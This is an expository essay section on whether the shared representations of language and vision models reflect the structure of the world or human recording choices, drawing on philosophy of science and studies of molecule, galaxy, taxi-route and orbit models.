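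## Is the shared structure that of the world or of human description?

A language model and a vision model could have similar kernels because both reflect the structure of the world, or because both reflect the choices people made when they wrote the text and took the photographs. Agreement scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Both may be partly right, since what people record depends partly on what the world is like.

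### How human choices could produce agreement

People are selective about which events they record. In the weather example, rain and sun rarely occur together, and their PMI is −1.32. But together they can produce a rainbow, which people like to record. Suppose the diarist and the photographer are both five times as likely to record a pair of moments with rain and sun as any other pair. The recorded share of such pairs, in each order, rises from 0.03 to 0.121. If rain and sun were independent in the records, the share would now be 0.135, so the PMI is −0.11. The diary and the photographs still have identical kernels, and perfect contrastive learners trained on them would agree completely. But both would misrepresent the weather, because in their kernels rain and sun are almost unrelated. Huh and colleagues avoid this problem in their derivation by assuming that every event leaves a record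 in every modality.

The captions in the experiments depend even more directly on human choices. Someone wrote each one for a particular image and probably mentioned what people tend to notice. Web pages and web photographs also cover many of the same subjects, such as weddings and football. Koepke and colleagues therefore expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories.

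Ramidi and Scharp point out that engineers design even the recording equipment around people. An ordinary photograph captures only light visible to humans, with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres. Photographers usually hold the camera at eye level, and the JPEG format discards detail that people tend not to notice. A species that flew or lived deep underwater would take very different pictures.

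Developers' methods could add to the agreement. Ramidi and Scharp compare embedding to compressing a text, a photograph and a spreadsheet into ZIP archives, which share a format although their contents differ. Landau and Keren suggest that some of the apparent agreement may reflect a growing number of chance correlations. Shuffling the captions is a good test of both ideas, because agreement caused by a common format or by chance would survive it, and most of the measured agreement doesn't. But shuffling can't show whether the world or human selection produced the link between an image and its caption, because it breaks that link in either case.

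### Fiction, practice and perception

Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a shared structure, but attribute it to the world as people experience it. Besides dragons and lukewarm water, they mention "Sherlock Holmes" and "round square", which refer to nothing, and words such as "and" and "if", which don't seem to be about the world. Some sentences only appear to describe something objective. "Tomorrow will be twice as hot as today" is true if the temperature rises from 5 to 10 degrees Celsius, but false if the same rise is measured in Fahrenheit, from 41 to 50. They also worry that the structure may be local to Earth, so that an intelligence from a very different planet would not share it.

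A realist, who thinks the shared structure is the world's, can reply that many of these cases still largely reflect the world. Artists assembled dragons from snakes, lizards and bats, so the neighbours of "dragon" reflect likenesses among real animals. The ratio of two temperatures depends on the scale, but if tomorrow will be hotter than today, that is true on both scales. A structure that held only on Earth could still be accurate about Earth. The reply fails for "Sherlock Holmes", which is close to "Watson" and "Baker Street" because of what Arthur Conan Doyle wrote, so the explanation from human description is correct there.

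*Reality and Practice* (2026) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. It accepts the evidence that models converge but argues that the mathematics doesn't require a Platonic reality, because a kernel contains only relations and the PMI derivation yields a statistic about the data. Wittgenstein observed that games have no single feature in common. They resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family, and people find it useful to have one word for them. On this reading, models converge on how people currently use words and images, a practice that keeps changing within limits set by the physical world.

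Given those physical limits, a realist can reply that whatever no practice could change belongs to the world. Boatbuilders in different cultures have different customs, for example, but all their boats have to float. The two views imply different results when a practice changes but the thing itself doesn't. In 2006 astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet. If "Pluto" is further from "Neptune" in a model trained on later text than in one trained on earlier text, the likely cause is the new classification, because Pluto is much the same as before.

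Koepke and colleagues' comparison with *Umwelten* puts more weight on disagreement. A tick perceives differences in temperature and a bat perceives echoes, so their worlds may overlap only a little. On this reading, an agreement score measures how well one model's map translates into the other's, rather than how close both are to an ideal map. This fits the poor agreement in fine structure better than the Platonic hypothesis does. A realist can reply that a road map and a geological map of the same county group places differently and can both be accurate, but this gives up the idea that accurate models must converge.

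Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, whose defenders argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't approaching the truth. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan replied with a list of successful theories whose central entities don't exist. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely agreed that light travels through an ether, and their theories made accurate predictions. Models that share data and training methods can agree on something false, just as scientists who share textbooks and instruments can.

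John Worrall defended a form of realism in 1989 by arguing that the structure of the ether theory had survived. Physicists still use Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light, though they have abandoned the ether. This fits the Platonic hypothesis, which is also about structure, but physicists could tell only in hindsight which part of the theory would last. Realists also stress agreement between independent methods. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of calculating the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance, using evidence that ranged from the jiggling of tiny particles in water to the blue of the sky. The results agreed closely, which helped convince sceptics that atoms exist.

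Perrin's argument depends on the independence of his methods. Two witnesses who each misread a number plate a tenth of the time will hardly ever report the same wrong number if they work independently, but will do so a tenth of the time if one copies the other. Language and vision models are partly independent, because their data come from different instruments but the same people. Data from outside everyday description therefore provide a better test.

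### Molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how 59 models represent molecules, materials and proteins. Some of the models process the three-dimensional positions of atoms, while others process a line of text, such as "CCO" for ethanol. On a version of CKA restricted to close neighbours, the two kinds of model had more similar representations of small molecules than language and vision models had of their shared data in 2024. General language models such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, given the same lines of text, matched the three-dimensional models about as closely as specialized text models did.

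This is close to the one-to-one observation that Huh and colleagues assume. The text specifies which atoms are bonded to which, and the small molecules in this collection varied little in shape, so the text preserved most of the relevant information.

Edamadaka and colleagues also tested whether better models agree more, using a dataset of materials that most of the three-dimensional models had been trained on. Models that predicted the materials' energies more accurately were more similar to the best model, while weak models differed from one another. This is the Anna Karenina scenario again, but in data that doesn't depend on what photographers choose to photograph.

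The pattern changed with larger and more varied molecules, which were unfamiliar to most of the models. Nearly all the models did poorly, yet their vectors contained almost the same information. They agreed less than before on close neighbours, but more on the overall arrangement. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had lost the same important features. Models can therefore agree closely because they miss the same features, and only a comparison with the true energies shows whether this is the case.

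Developers' choices also clearly affected how similar the models were. On familiar materials, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same design, while on unfamiliar molecules the design mattered more. One family, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well without resembling the other good models, although a competing model did much better on a broader test. Human choices influence even the energies, because researchers calculated many of them using approximations in quantum theory, and the models could share the errors in those approximations.

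### Measured properties of galaxies

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested models against galaxy properties that astronomers have estimated independently. They gave images of 45,000 galaxies to models from several families, most of which had trained on everyday images or on images with text. They fitted linear probes to estimate three properties: the total mass of a galaxy's stars, how fast it forms new stars relative to that mass, and its redshift, which is how much its light has stretched on the way to Earth and indicates its distance. Larger models generally gave better estimates. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.59 for images from a ground-based telescope and 0.51 for images from the James Webb Space Telescope.

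Models that gave better estimates also had higher neighbour scores with the other models, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.43 for the two telescopes. CKA showed no such trend, which fits Gröger and colleagues' view that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. Borrell and colleagues also compared the image models with a model trained on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. Image models that estimated the physical properties more accurately had neighbours that better matched the spectral model's, even after correcting for the image models' size and family.

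To check whether the physical properties contributed to the agreement, the researchers took 21 pairs of models and removed the directions that the probes had identified. Agreement fell in every pair, but removing random directions did not lower it. This is better evidence for the realist than a correlation with general ability, because it connects part of the agreement to particular facts about galaxies.

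The evidence has weaknesses. As DINOv3 models got larger, they became less like the other models, and most of the comparisons leave that family out. Images and spectra are also partly related, since the colours in an image roughly summarise a spectrum. Astronomy has a version of the rainbow problem too. Telescopes miss faint galaxies, so the distant ones in a sample tend to be unusually massive, and the probes' directions for mass and distance reflect this bias. The results support the view that vision models share some of the structure of the physical world, but none of the models was text-only, so the results don't show that text prediction recovers it.

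### Accurate predictions without the right structure

The realist argument also assumes that a model has to learn the true structure to predict well. Researchers can test this assumption in experiments with a single source of data whose true structure they know.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real rides, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. The models chose a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their vectors also appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

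The researchers then tested whether the models treated places consistently. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow exactly the same onward routes, while two that end at different intersections should differ in at least one. By these tests, the models were very far from having the true street map. When the researchers reconstructed the map that the models' routes implied, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers added detours.

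A simple game shows how a model can do so well without the map. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has the complete structure if it is always right about which next steps are legal. But a model that is only almost always right may still lack much of it.

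Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did a similar experiment with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to give the force of gravity on each planet, which according to Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the model's answers. It found a different one in each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

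The 2025 study also tested networks trained on moves from the board game Othello. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, which complicates the idea that predicting moves makes a network track every piece. Similarly, a text-only model might keep only the distinctions in the world that affect the next word.

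In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure with planets to the way the earlier study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token with a random initial vector, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a probe could recover the coordinates only with an R² of about 0.86. The model had learned roughly where a planet was, but had lost much of the fine detail needed to calculate distances.

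Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training, so the model learned to handle small errors. They also varied how many recent positions the model could use, then probed its vectors for the force and for the shape of the orbit.

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the model was given two positions, its vectors contained an almost exact value for the force, as in Newton's mechanics. When it was given 100, they contained the dimensions of the ellipse, as in Johannes Kepler's earlier description, and its predictions were more accurate. Models trained on the same data can therefore learn different structures that are both true of the orbits, and the model that predicts better may not be the one that contains the cause. This is stronger evidence against the existence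 of a single best representation than against the accuracy of the representations.

However, Liu and colleagues had made the problem easier. Their sun always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas the earlier study varied the masses. They also relied on probes, which can't show that a model would apply the force to a new task.

Huh and colleagues have a good reply to the taxi and orbit results, because their hypothesis concerns models that must do many tasks. Newton's law might be more useful than a collection of ellipses to a model that also had to predict tides and the paths of rockets. But like the models that failed to learn the force well, language models start with unrelated vectors for their tokens and can use long stretches of earlier input. Having to do many tasks may lead them to learn deeper structure, but accurate prediction alone doesn't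 guarantee that they will.

### What would separate the explanations?

The two explanations make different predictions where human records misrepresent the world. In the rainbow example, an automatic weather station that recorded every moment would give the true PMI for rain and sun, unlike the diary and the photographs. A language model whose kernel was closer to the station's would have recovered something about the weather that the diary's word counts distort. It could do this if the diarist had also written that rainbows are rare.

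Some studies remove part of the human influence. Ramidi and Scharp describe one by Murugaboopathy and colleagues, who compared satellite images of neighbourhoods with descriptions that a language model had produced from memory. After the researchers fitted a mapping between the two, the median similarity was about 0.60. Photographers didn't choose what the satellite images show, so their tastes can't explain this result, but the fitting may have increased the similarity.

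Ramidi and Scharp also cite work by Cichy and colleagues, who found that 92 pictures of objects produced similarly structured brain activity in people and macaques. Macaques don't use human language, so some of this structure probably doesn't depend on it. The structure may still depend on the kind of brain both species have, and on the pictures, which people chose.

A more decisive test could use a simulated world, as Ramidi and Scharp propose, because researchers would know its true state. They could change what simulated writers and photographers choose to record without changing the world. They would train a language model on the writers' text, one vision model on the photographers' pictures, and another on pictures from cameras that record at random times and places. If the language model agreed with the photographers' model but much less with the random cameras' model, and its kernel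 changed whenever the writers' preferences did, the shared structure would come mainly from human selection. If the language model agreed equally well with both vision models, and its kernel stayed close to the true frequencies even when the preferences changed, the shared structure would be that of the world.
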